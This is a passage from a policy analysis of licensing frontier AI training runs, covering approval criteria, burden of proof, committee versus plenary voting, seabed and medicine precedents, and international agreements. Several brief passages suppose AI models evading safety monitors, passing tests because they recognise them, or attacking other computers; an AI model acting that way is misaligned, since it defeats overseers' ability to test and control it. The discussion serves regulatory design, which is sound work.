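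If approval were discretionary, a developer would not know what it had to show, and officials could refuse one company and approve another on similar evidence. Anthropic faced this kind of uncertainty when the government suspended its models in June 2026. Discretion can also make approval too lenient, since an official who wants a favoured company to win a race can call its run a public benefit to justify approval.

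Supporters of open discretion could reply that a broad standard becomes clearer as the body publishes its decisions and courts review them. This works better when there are many cases. Because there are only a few frontier runs a year and methods keep changing, developers might have little useful precedent.

Elections make the problem worse. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is unclear what form AI legislation will take. If the new Congress passed a licensing law, President Trump's appointees would be the first to administer it, so legislators who distrust them would have a reason to write detailed criteria into the law.

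### What the criteria could measure

Most possible criteria concern a model's capabilities, the safeguards around it, the security of its weights or the developer's conduct.

| Kind of criterion | Example | Can reviewers check it before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | Forecast score of no more than 50% on private cybersecurity tasks | Only as a forecast | Misses abilities that nobody tests |
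| Required safeguard | Monitors alert staff within 30 minutes | Yes, using existing models | A more capable model may evade the monitors |
| Security level | Site can stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Yes, by inspection | Attackers improve |
| Developer conduct | Company reports incidents promptly and controls access to the weights | Yes, from its records | Good conduct with earlier models may not be enough for a new one |

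Guaranteed approval works best when the criteria are security levels and required safeguards, because inspectors can test them directly. A capability limit is less suitable before training, when reviewers have only a forecast, but they could use it to decide whether a run continues after a hold point.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation should focus on the large companies developing frontier AI and on their activities as a whole, including how they protect secret algorithms and watch for sabotage by employees. These duties would still make sense if developers changed how they train models. But a requirement general enough to last, such as adequate protection against insiders, leaves officials to judge what is adequate. A more precise requirement would give developers more certainty but would probably need revision sooner.

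Some proposed limits are too vague to support a guarantee of approval. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI. He asks whether a developer would break the ban by using a coding agent to improve its training software. Reviewers could reasonably disagree, so a criterion based on this term would give officials almost as much discretion as a public-interest standard.

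### Who revises the criteria, and what happens to pending applications?

Developers know the technology best, but they have an obvious interest in easy tests. Lorica argues that developers should give regulators technical advice but not write their own rules.

The two bills before Congress differ on whether revisions need congressional approval. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could change the definition of an advanced AI system only with that approval, according to Congress Docket. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would let the head of a new department, acting alone, change the Act's threshold. Requiring congressional approval protects developers from sudden changes, but a contested revision might take nine months, long enough for three consecutive 87-day runs. A department head could act much faster but could also change the rules to help or punish a particular company.

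A licensing body could revise its criteria on a schedule, perhaps every six months, and also in emergencies. An emergency criterion would take effect immediately but expire after 90 days unless the body consulted developers and outside experts and then confirmed it.

Each revision would also need a rule for applications already under review. If the old criteria still applied to them, developers could finish preparing without starting again, as aircraft manufacturers usually can. But companies would rush to apply before a stricter test took effect, perhaps for runs they had barely planned. If the new criteria applied at once, a developer could reserve its chips and then fail because the criteria had changed.

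When criteria change, the body could still judge a complete application by the old criteria for a limited time, such as six months, and require the developer to start the run within that period. An emergency criterion would apply to everyone, including these applicants. For a run already under way, a new test could apply at the next hold point, unless the danger was serious enough to stop the run immediately.

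### How much does a pass tell the licensing body?

Suppose developers propose 1,000 runs, of which 50 are dangerous. On a given test, 90% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the safe ones fail.

| | Dangerous runs | Safe runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Fail the test | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Pass the test | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Among the 860 runs that pass, five are dangerous. A pass therefore lowers the risk from 5% to about 0.6%.

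Suppose 860 runs meet the criteria, of which 855 are safe and 5 are dangerous. Whether that risk is low enough to approve them all depends on how much harm a dangerous run causes. If each safe run produces one unit of benefit and each dangerous run causes 100 units of harm, approving all 860 produces 855 units of benefit and 500 of harm, so approval is worthwhile on average. If each dangerous run causes 1,000 units of harm, the total harm is 5,000, and the licensing body should refuse all 860, including the safe ones.

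Approval stops being worthwhile when the harm exceeds 171 times the benefit (855 divided by 5). Without the test, the limit would be 19 times (950 divided by 50). The test is equally accurate whether the harm is 100 or 1,000 units, but at 1,000 units a pass is not enough to justify a licence.

A second test might help. If it were just as accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 0.5 dangerous runs and 770 safe runs per 1,000 proposals would pass both. Approval would then be worthwhile even if each dangerous run caused 1,000 units of harm, although the body would refuse 19% of the safe runs. However, a model that recognises tests might pass both for that reason, and the second test would then add very little.

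#### Why the real numbers are unknown

The result also depends heavily on how many proposed runs are dangerous in the first place.

| Dangerous share of proposed runs | Risk after a pass | Approval is worthwhile if harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 891 times the benefit |
| 5% | 0.6% | 171 times the benefit |
| 20% | 2.7% | 36 times the benefit |

Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Regulators have no long record of frontier runs to sort into safe and dangerous. They also can't measure how often a test catches dangerous runs without a set of runs already known to be dangerous. Researchers could deliberately train small models to misbehave and see how many the test catches, but the results might not apply to a much larger model that became dangerous by accident.

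The size of the harm is just as uncertain. A licensing body should therefore use this calculation to find out which assumptions matter, not to decide applications. If reviewers believe a run could cause thousands of times more harm than benefit, they should ask for much stronger evidence than a single pass.

### Decisions without probabilities

Economists distinguish ordinary risk from situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is. Carpenter and Ezell think this may be true of many dangers from AI. They also describe a deeper uncertainty, in which nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. An approval body can write criteria for dangers it can list, even without probabilities, but not for dangers nobody has imagined. This is a good reason for it to keep some power to refuse applications that meet its criteria.

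Carpenter and Ezell warn against assuming that the worst past event is the worst that could happen. They also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest possible rule merely because someone can describe a scenario in which the world ends. Regulators also need to consider how people would probably respond as the danger developed.

The body can decide without probabilities by choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between what happens and the best result the body could have achieved. Using the earlier figures, approving a dangerous run would cause a regret of 100 units and refusing a safe one would cause a regret of one, so the method favours refusal. But it would also favour refusing almost everything else with a small benefit and a conceivable disaster, so it is too crude to use alone.

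The choice changes if the body can approve only part of a run. A developer might train a model to the first hold point, where its abilities should still be close to those of existing models. The body would accept a limited risk and get a checkpoint to test. This works only if the early part of the run is much safer than the rest, which may not be true if the training method is new or the site is easy to break into.

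### Developers choose what to submit

The calculation above also assumes that developers propose the same runs whatever the rules are. In practice, they would abandon some projects, change others and apply when they expected to pass. Carpenter and Ting modeled this process mathematically in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) and tested the model on medicines.

In the model, a firm is unsure of its product's quality but has some private information about it, while the regulator knows only how common good products are. The firm can pay for up to two experiments, each of which publicly succeeds or fails. It can then apply for approval or withdraw. Both sides want a good product, but the regulator has a higher standard.

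In an example that follows the model's rules, quality is the chance that an experiment succeeds. Before any public experiment, the firm has private information equivalent to ten earlier trials, with three successes for a stronger product and two for a weaker one. Half of all products are stronger and half are weaker, and the regulator wants an expected quality of at least 32%.

Each firm now runs one public experiment. If it succeeds, the estimate rises to four successes in 11 (36%) for a stronger product and three in 11 (27%) for a weaker one. The regulator cannot tell stronger products from weaker ones, but it knows that stronger ones succeed more often and should make up 60% of the successful products. The average estimate for the successful products is therefore about 33%, just above the standard. The regulator approves them all, although it would reject 40% of them if it knew what the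 firms knew.

Carpenter and Ting conclude that a regulator can discourage the worst products but often cannot screen out those just below its standard. When weaker products are more common, the regulator's best strategy may be to reject some applications at random, so that firms with weak products gain less by applying. A licensing body could hardly defend random refusals, but unannounced tests could have some of the same effect by discouraging developers that know their models are weak from applying.

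In the model, every experiment is public, but in AI testing some are not. Suppose a developer could secretly take the test in the earlier example three times and report only its best result. If the attempts were independent, 27% of dangerous runs would pass at least once, instead of 10%. Approval would then be worthwhile only if the harm was less than about 70 times the benefit.

#### Evidence from medicines

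Regulators can wrongly approve a bad product or wrongly refuse a good one. The painkiller Vioxx is a prominent example of the first mistake. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, and an FDA scientist suggested that it had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. As an example of the second, critics of the FDA claimed that a delay in approving a heart drug had caused more than 10,000 deaths a year, though Carpenter and Ting note that no rigorous statistical study supports this figure.

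Wrongful refusals are hard to study because nobody sees how a refused product would have performed. Carpenter and Ting therefore examined only wrongful approvals, using signs such as later safety withdrawals. Among drugs that larger firms developed slowly, greater experience was associated with fewer wrongful approvals, and a typical difference in experience corresponded to a drop of nine percentage points in the error rate. For drugs that firms developed quickly, the model predicts the opposite, but the evidence was mixed and one group contained only 18 drugs.

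This offers only limited support for judging a developer by its past conduct. The study does not measure the severity of each mistake, and severity matters greatly for AI. But it does suggest that a company's experience is a poor substitute for testing, especially when the company wants a quick decision.

### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is incomplete, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under most licensing proposals described earlier, the developer must show that a run is acceptably safe. Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden on the government. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the danger was foreseeable and close, and that it could cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The draft applies to releasing or using a model, but legislators could write a similar rule for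 training.

The size of the possible harm is a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. Common Dreams argues that the law can rely on compensation after a chemical plant explodes, but no payment could make up for an existential catastrophe. In the earlier example, where the harm would be 100 times the benefit, the body should refuse any run with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the government had to prove that danger was more likely than not, it would have to allow a run with a 20% chance of being dangerous.

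A developer can fairly object that nobody can prove an untrained model will never cause harm. The law should therefore require evidence for specific claims, such as that the cluster has no route to the internet and that its safeguards would contain a model as capable as forecast. If reviewers suspect a danger outside those claims, they should have to explain it, and the developer should have to respond.

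#### What should silence mean?

A law with a deadline must also specify what happens if the licensing body misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed body approves runs that nobody has reviewed. In the earlier example, each of those runs has a 5% chance of being dangerous, compared with 0.6% for one that has passed the test. Developers might also try to make the body miss its deadline by sending very long applications shortly before a holiday or a change of leadership.

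If a run needs explicit approval, it can stall without the regulator issuing a refusal that the developer could appeal. The regulator's silence could count as approval for low-risk steps, as it does under the 30-day rule for early drug trials, but not for a whole frontier run.

For frontier runs, the law could follow the American approach to reactors, in which a regulator that misses a deadline loses fees but the applicant does not automatically get a licence. The law could require the licensing body to refund the application fee and send the case to a more senior official with a short second deadline. If that official also failed to act, a court could order the body to make a decision without ruling on whether the run was safe.

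Deadlines might lead reviewers to approve more bad applications, but the evidence from drug approvals is inconclusive. Since a 1992 law, drug companies have paid fees to fund faster FDA reviews. Carpenter and Ting found that shorter approval times were associated with fewer wrongful approvals, but the result was statistically significant for only one of their two measures. Better methods for detecting drug hazards might also explain the association.

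### A guarantee for familiar runs

The case for guaranteed approval is strongest when reviewers have seen very similar runs before, because the published tests are more likely to cover the important dangers. Officials then have less need for a power to refuse runs that pass those tests. A licensing law could therefore guarantee approval for familiar runs that pass and keep a limited power to refuse novel ones.

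A run might count as familiar if it met four conditions:

- It uses no more than 10% more compute than a licensed run that passed all its hold points.
- It uses the same training methods and gives the model the same tools.
- Its forecast capabilities are within the range that the developer's safeguards have already handled.
- The developer has had no serious unresolved incident since the earlier run.

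The 10% limit is only an example. It should always use the same earlier run as its baseline, so that small increases can't add up. If a new run stayed within the limit and met the licence criteria, the body would have to approve it within 30 days. The guarantee would cover only permission to start, and the developer would still have to pass each hold point.

A novel run that met the criteria would normally get a licence, but the body could refuse one for up to 90 days if it gave written reasons. It would have to describe a specific danger that the criteria miss and name a test or safeguard that could resolve it. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, thinks short delays to complete safety testing are a reasonable compromise.

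Suppose a developer applies to use continuous training for the first time. It meets every criterion, but reviewers suspect the model could gradually learn to avoid its monitors between tests. The body refuses the licence for 90 days and asks the developer to try the method on a much smaller model. If the monitors keep working, the body grants the licence with frequent tests. If they fail, it adds a criterion for continuous training that every later applicant must also meet.

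The design would encourage developers to describe novel runs as familiar. The body would have to decide for itself which runs are familiar, and a developer that concealed a new method should lose the guarantee for its later runs. Developers might also avoid useful innovations, including safer training methods, because using them would make approval less certain. The body could reduce this problem by testing new safety methods with developers before they apply for approval.

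The time limit is harder to set, because 90 days may not be enough to investigate an unfamiliar danger. The body could renew the refusal once, but only with new evidence or a clear explanation of what it still needs to learn. After that, it would have to either grant a licence, perhaps only up to an early hold point, or adopt a criterion that the run fails. If the danger might be catastrophic and irreversible, legislators could allow further renewals, though developers would then be less sure when a refusal would end.

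## Should a committee or the full membership decide?

Whatever the criteria are, someone has to judge whether a run is familiar and whether a suspected danger justifies a refusal. A small committee could do this, or the licensing body's full membership (the plenary) could. The choice matters much more in an international body, where the plenary could be more than 100 governments, than in a national one, where it might be five commissioners who can all read the file and meet the same week.

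Experts and members divide the work differently in three international systems, which cover seabed mining, the outer limits of countries' continental shelves, and medicines in the European Union.

### Mining the deep seabed

Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company needs approval from the International Seabed Authority to mine the seabed beyond national waters. All 172 members of the Authority (blue News, *Deep-sea mining*, 2026) sit in its Assembly and elect a Council of 36, which decides on individual projects. A Legal and Technical Commission of 41 experts examines each application first. Of these experts, 33 took part in the Commission's session in early 2026, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Legal and Technical Commission Concludes First Part of 31st Session* (2026).

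The voting rules make it much harder for the Council to refuse a mining plan than to approve one. Under a 1994 agreement, reproduced in ChanRobles Virtual Law Library's *Section 3. Decision-Making*, the expert commission votes by simple majority. If the commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the Council members present and voting reject it, including a majority in each of four groups of countries called chambers.

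Three of the chambers have only four seats each. One is for major consumers or importers of the minerals, one for the largest investors in seabed mining and one for major exporters that mine on land. The developing countries in the other 24 seats form the fourth chamber.

If all 36 members vote, two members of a four-seat chamber can force the Council to approve a plan that the other 34 vote to reject, because a 2–2 split in that chamber is not a majority against the plan. In the expert commission, 17 votes would be enough to recommend the plan if 33 members took part.

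If the experts recommend refusal or make no recommendation, the plan's supporters need two-thirds of the Council's votes, and a majority against the plan in any one chamber blocks it. Three members of a four-seat chamber could then stop a mine that the other 33 supported. The same governments could therefore approve or refuse the same mine, depending on what the experts recommended.

If the International Seabed Authority's Council does not decide on a recommended plan within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. The plenary Assembly cannot easily intervene. The Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI* (2025) calls the Assembly its "supreme organ", but on any matter that the Council also handles, the Assembly must base its decision on the Council's recommendation or, if it disagrees, send the matter back.

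#### The dispute over provisional approval

In June 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to finish its mining regulations, according to IISD, a research institute. If the Council missed the deadline, it would have to "consider and provisionally approve" any pending plan without them.

Governments disagreed about what this meant. The International Seabed Authority's *Co-Facilitators’ Briefing Note* (2023) summarises a discussion of whether the Council could reject a plan after considering it, or postpone its decision until certain conditions were met. A few delegations thought the clause only required the Council to make its best efforts.

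Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) warned that the voting rule could force the Council to approve a mine that the vast majority of its members opposed. It discussed having the Council ask the experts for a full report without a recommendation, so that the mine's supporters, rather than its opponents, would need two-thirds of the votes. A licensing law for training runs should specify whether experts must make a recommendation, because omitting one can change the result.

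The mining regulations are still unfinished. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) reports that the Council met in March 2026 without completing them or approving any mining. A campaigner quoted in Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* counted more than 30 unresolved disagreements that month. The Assembly's session also ended without agreement around the start of August. By then, more than 45 countries wanted a moratorium.

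The Authority can act faster when it already has rules to apply. UK Seabed Resources applied to explore for minerals on 23 May 2012. The Authority's experts reported 56 days later (International Seabed Authority, *Report and recommendations of the Legal and Technical Commission*, 2012), and the Council acted on their report eight days after that (International Seabed Authority, *Decision of the Council relating to a request for approval*, 2012). This was an easier case because exploration is less controversial than mining, but it suggests that a large membership causes the most delay when it is still arguing about policy.

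#### A company that went elsewhere

The United States does not belong to the Authority, and the mining company TMC is now seeking an American permit. According to TMC (2026), the US agency reviewing its application said in November 2026 that it expected to decide on an important preliminary step by mid-December. An AI developer could likewise look for a friendlier government if an international licensing body were deadlocked.

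The Authority's experts responded to TMC's American plans by investigating whether two TMC subsidiaries had broken their exploration contracts. The subsidiaries took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an international court. In July 2026 the court unanimously ordered the Authority to tell both companies enough about the inquiry's procedures and questions for them to respond properly, according to TMC (2026). The orders are provisional and do not settle whether either side broke the rules, but they show that an expert committee needs fair procedures of its own even when another body makes the final decision.

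### Continental shelves and European medicines

The Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf examines countries' claims to seabed more than 200 nautical miles from their coasts. Its full membership, the plenary, is 21 scientists elected by the member states of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A subcommission of seven studies each claim and drafts recommendations, which the plenary can adopt by a two-thirds vote. Members from the country making the claim cannot join the subcommission, but they can take part in the plenary.

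In 2008 Japan submitted a claim that depended partly on Okinotorishima, a tiny reef in the Pacific. China and South Korea objected that it was only a rock and could not give Japan a continental shelf. In 2012 the plenary adopted recommendations on other parts of the claim but took no action on the subcommission's draft for one area near the reef, pending resolution of the dispute. The plenary had good reason to avoid a legal question that geologists could not answer, but waiting let two rival governments hold up part of the claim. If governments could object to each other's training runs, the licensing body would need someone with the power to settle those objections.

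The European Union combines national representation with expertise when it reviews medicines. Each member country nominates an expert to the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, which can add up to five more. Two members lead separate assessments of a new drug, and the committee has up to 210 days to give its opinion, not counting time the company spends answering questions. The European Commission makes the decision after consulting representatives of the national governments. If it intends to depart from the committee's opinion, it must explain why in detail.

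The last step can take months, as it did for lecanemab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The committee opposed the drug in July 2024 because of the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. After the company asked for a re-examination, the committee recommended it in November for a narrower group of patients. The European Commission then asked the committee to consider newer safety information. The committee confirmed its opinion in February 2025, and the Commission approved the drug in April, five months after the favourable opinion. A delay of that length would be longer than the 87-day run in the earlier example.

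| | Seabed mining | Continental shelf | European medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | 41-member commission | Seven-member subcommission | Committee of national nominees and added experts |
| Decision | 36-member Council | 21-member plenary | European Commission |
| What it takes to reject the experts' recommendation | Two-thirds of votes, with a majority in every chamber | More than a third of votes | A detailed written explanation |

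### What each kind of body does well

Committees have an advantage in expertise. A licensing body might find five people who understand both reinforcement learning and computer security, but it could hardly expect every member government to send one.

Committees also make it easier to keep secrets. Suppose each person who reads a developer's training methods has an independent 1% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5% with five readers and 64% with 101. The real figures are unknown, and some governments might spy.

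A committee can also decide faster than the full membership. The Seabed Authority's Assembly normally meets once a year, although it can call special sessions. A body on that timetable could not release three hold points in an 87-day run.

Governments may be more willing to accept a decision by the full membership, especially if a training run in one country could harm people in others. A wider membership can also raise questions that specialists overlook. But government representatives may not speak for everyone affected. Frank Murphy, an advocate from French Polynesia, told Grist that negotiators had once removed every Indigenous rights provision his group had added to the draft seabed rules. Later drafts made progress, but his group still had no vote.

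A plenary should also be harder for a developer to control, because a company would need to win over 51 members of a 101-member plenary to secure a majority, compared with three members of a five-person committee. However, the voting arithmetic shows that this protection is weaker than it looks.

### When do more voters make a better decision?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how reliable majority votes are when people vote independently. A larger group is more likely to reach the right answer if each voter is right more often than wrong, and less likely if each voter is wrong more often than right.

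Suppose five experts judge a run independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The chance that exactly three are right is 31%, that exactly four are right is 36%, and that all five are right is 17%, so the majority has an 84% chance of being right.

| Group | Chance each member is right | Chance the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 experts | 70% | 84% |
| 101 members | 45% | 16% |
| 101 members | 50% | 50% |
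| 101 members | 55% | 84% |
| 101 members | 60% | 98% |

A plenary whose members are right 55% of the time does as well as the five experts, and one whose members are right 60% of the time does much better. The case for a small committee therefore depends on whether the plenary's members are right more than half the time.

People who know nothing about a run should be right about half the time if safe and dangerous runs are equally common. If 101 members average only 45%, something must be misleading them, such as a persuasive but false claim by the developer. But if many members have heard the same claim, their votes are no longer independent, so the 16% figure is only a rough guide.

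#### Requiring more votes

A committee can approve fewer dangerous runs by requiring more than a simple majority. With three votes out of five, the experts would approve 16% of dangerous runs and refuse 16% of safe ones. If four votes were required, they would approve 3% of dangerous runs but refuse 47% of safe ones.

The best rule depends on how much harm a dangerous run would cause. The table below uses the earlier assumption that 50 of 1,000 proposed runs are dangerous and that each safe run produces one unit of benefit. The last three columns show total benefit minus total harm.

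| Votes needed | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs approved | Harm of 10 units per dangerous run | Harm of 100 units | Harm of 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 8.2 | 795 | 714 | −20 | −7,359 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.5 | 502 | 486 | 348 | −1,037 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.1 | 160 | 158 | 148 | 38 |

A simple majority is best if the harm is 10 units, and four votes out of five if it is 100. At 1,000 units, only a unanimity rule gives a positive result, although it means refusing 83% of safe runs. American officials already require unanimity to give a foreign chip buyer trusted status. For training runs, the same rule would make sense only if a mistake could be catastrophic or the experts were much more accurate than 70%.

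#### Shared information

The experts would probably read the same application and see the same test results. If those results were misleading, several of them would make the same mistake.

Suppose that in half of all cases the five experts rely on the same evidence and vote together, and are still right 70% of the time. In the other half, they vote independently. A simple majority would then approve 23% of dangerous runs instead of 16%, and a four-vote rule would approve 17% instead of 3%. Requiring a fourth vote helps much less when the fourth expert often makes the same mistake as the other three.

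The licensing body could reduce this problem by having two teams assess the evidence separately, as the European medicines committee does. The experts could also record their views before they meet. They should still discuss the case afterwards, because one of them may have noticed a fact that makes the others' judgements more accurate, a benefit that Condorcet's calculation leaves out.

#### Shared interests

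If two of the five experts hope to work for the developer and always vote to approve, the committee would approve a dangerous run if at least one of the other three made a mistake. The chance of this is 66%, compared with 16% for an independent committee. Requiring four votes to approve would reduce the chance to 22%.

A developer could also sway a vote of the full membership. Suppose 10 of the 101 members always support the developer and the other 91 are right 55% of the time. The chance of a wrongful approval rises from 16% without the bloc to about 54% with it, because a small bloc can tip a close vote. It is hard to buy a majority of a large membership, but a developer may not need to if the other members are only slightly better than chance.

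Rules on conflicts of interest would help in both cases. The body could exclude experts who have recently worked for the applicant, and governments could disclose their investments in the applicant. A government that wants its own companies to win would be harder to deal with, since that interest is part of why it joined.

### Four ways to combine them

A licensing body does not have to choose one or the other. It could combine a committee with a plenary in at least four ways:

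- The committee advises, and the plenary decides.
- The committee decides unless enough members call the case in, which means taking it to the plenary.
- The committee decides, and the plenary can reverse it only by a supermajority, such as two-thirds.
- The run goes ahead only if both approve.

The table compares these rules for a five-person committee whose members are right 70% of the time and a plenary of 101. Everyone votes independently, so the plenary's members do not just follow the committee. Under the second rule, the plenary calls in one case in ten, chosen at random.

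| Rule | Wrongful approvals if plenary members are right 45% of the time | Wrongful approvals at 55% | Wrongful refusals at 45% | Wrongful refusals at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee advises | 84% | 16% | 84% | 16% |
| Call-in | 23% | 16% | 23% | 16% |
| Reversal by two-thirds | 17% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| Both must agree | 14% | 3% | 87% | 29% |

An advisory committee gives the least protection against a badly informed full membership. Members might still follow its advice, as the FDA usually does with its own committees, and their accuracy would then be close to the committee's 84%. Publishing the advice encourages members to follow it, which is one benefit of the public letters that the US reactor safeguards committee writes.

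Requiring both the committee and the full membership to approve a run looks attractive if the members are well informed, since it cuts approvals of dangerous runs to 3%. If the members are badly informed, the rule would refuse 87% of safe runs and still approve 14% of dangerous ones.

In this model, the plenary would hardly ever reverse the committee under the two-thirds rule. A reversal would take 68 votes, and even if members were right 55% of the time, the plenary would correct fewer than 1% of the committee's mistakes. A reversal becomes likely only when many members have the same reason to object. They might all have learned of an accident in a similar run, which would make reversal useful, or they might all resent the applicant's home country. Reversal is even harder under the seabed version, because the objecting members must also include a majority in every chamber.

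#### Making call-in useful

Calling in cases at random achieves little, but members might be able to spot some of the committee's mistakes. Suppose they called in half of its wrongful approvals and nothing else. If each plenary member were right 55% of the time, the rate of wrongful approvals would fall from 16% to about 9%. At 45%, it would fall only to 15%.

The number of members needed to call in a case should be high enough to discourage governments from harassing a rival's developers. Minorities in the Seabed Authority's Assembly have two limited powers of this kind. A fifth of the members can delay the first vote on an important question by up to five days. A quarter can ask for a court's opinion on whether a proposal complies with the Convention, and the Assembly cannot vote until the court answers.

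A licensing body for training runs could let a quarter of its members refer a case to the full membership within five days of the committee's decision, provided they identify an error or a danger that the committee missed. The full membership would then need its own deadline, perhaps 14 days, and the run could not start until the members had voted. American export licensing also sends cases to more senior officials only when someone objects.

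Members would need a summary of every decision to judge which cases to call in. The summary could include the amount of compute, a general description of the new training methods, the main dangers and how each expert voted. If the plenary took up a case, only a few cleared people from each region would see the full file.

### How would this work in an international AI agreement?

Proposals for international AI licensing differ on whether an international body would decide on individual training runs. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a global moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Other proposals give more detail on who would decide.

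#### Two governments with a veto

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give the United States and China control. The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. It would ban the 87-day run in the earlier example, which uses 600 times the upper limit.

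An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. It would appoint a Director-General to run a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips and review research and training. Other countries could join the coalition, and the Council could invite some to its discussions, but they could not vote unless the Council admitted them as members. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer governments have to approve each change.

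A government would have to report any covered run in its jurisdiction before the run started and give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Both would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. Meeting the published criteria would therefore not guarantee approval.

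If the two inspectors were each right 70% of the time and judged independently, they would approve 9% of dangerous runs and refuse 51% of safe ones. National rivalry could make them refuse many more safe runs. If one inspector also blocked half of the other country's safe runs for strategic reasons, about 75% of those runs would be refused. A company in France or India would depend on two foreign inspectors, and its own government could not outvote them.

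The draft also lets either member of the Executive Council veto the technical body's decisions. This is almost the reverse of the seabed rule, under which even two-thirds of the seabed Council cannot always overturn the experts. The veto suits an agreement between two governments that distrust each other, because neither has to accept a decision it considers dangerous. But the draft makes no exception for orders to pause a run. Read literally, it would let the United States veto a pause on an American run that worried the technical body. The agreement would be safer if the veto covered approvals but not pauses.

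#### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving decisions on individual training runs to national regulators. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators met them. Those standards could require national licences for frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Participating countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to them.

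The organisation's membership would vote on less urgent questions, such as whether a country's regulator is competent, where a delay of several months would matter much less than during a training run. Trager and colleagues want both leading AI countries and others on the organisation's board, along with technical and civil society experts. The board could reserve some seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. The countries holding those seats would change as others caught up.

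They favour certifying countries rather than companies mainly to protect secrets. Powerful countries broadly agree on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but some might use an AI inspection to learn about a rival's technology. National regulators would see the training methods, while the international organisation would mainly examine the regulators.

Some standards would still depend on secret knowledge. A compute threshold, for example, has to reflect how efficiently the best developers can train a model. Trager and colleagues point out that regulators could estimate that efficiency from a model's training compute and test scores without seeing the algorithms. For more sensitive information, they suggest following the IAEA, where governments can brief the director general and a few staff privately.

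A government may be reluctant to restrain its own leading company, which is the weakness of this approach. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared self-inspection to a sign in a lift saying that the building's owner had checked it. Certification reduces the problem only if the organisation examines how the regulator handled real applications. For example, it could choose a few completed runs each year and ask the national reviewers to explain their decisions.

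#### Inspecting projects

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would work more closely with individual projects. National regulators would still approve the runs, but the agency would develop common safeguards and check that companies and data centres followed them. It could begin by comparing companies' published promises with independent findings, then test remote monitoring and eventually send inspectors to data centres. In Belfield's view, this approach differs from certifying countries only in degree.

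Monitoring projects directly would make it harder for a government to hide a weak review. It would also expose more secrets, although remote checks on chips, like those described earlier, would reveal less than an inspection. Belfield's proposal deals mainly with the agency's tasks, so a treaty would still have to set the agency's voting rules. A two-thirds reversal rule could suit the safeguards, because experts could update them quickly and the membership would intervene only if most governments objected.

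| | MIRI draft | Belfield's agency | Certification of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a run? | American and Chinese inspectors together | National regulator | National regulator |
| Who could veto it? | Either inspector | National regulator | National regulator |
| Who sees secret data? | Technical body's staff and the inspectors | National regulator; later, the agency's inspectors to some extent | National regulator; a few international staff if necessary |
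| Who could stop it urgently? | Technical body, subject to either government's veto | National regulator | National regulator |

#### Stopping a run urgently

If a model began attacking other computers, none of these systems could wait for the full membership to meet. Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General could change the rules immediately by lowering the compute thresholds or widening the limits on research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless every member of the Executive Council agreed to keep it. Under the certification approach, the international organisation's strongest response would be to withdraw a country's certificate, probably too late to affect the run that caused the alarm.

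Someone close to a training run, such as an inspector at the data centre or an official at the national regulator, should be able to stop it without first getting a committee's permission. An international body could have the same power if it had its own access to the monitoring system.

But if any one of five experts could stop a run indefinitely, false alarms would be a serious problem. If each expert is right 70% of the time, at least one would wrongly object to a safe checkpoint in 83% of cases. A licensing law could limit a stop ordered by one expert to 48 hours, which would cost about $19 million on the cluster in the earlier example. Extending the stop would require three of the five votes. A government that disagreed could ask the plenary to review the decision, but the run would stay paused until the plenary voted.

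## Could a licensing body be fast, expert and independent enough?

The rules on voting and appeals depend on a licensing body that can hire people who understand frontier training, decide quickly enough to keep developers' chips from sitting idle, and resist pressure from companies and politicians. The closest existing organisations are the government institutes that test AI models. They have shown that officials can do skilled technical work, but they are small, they cannot refuse permission, and the American one has lost much of its independence.

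### Staff and budgets

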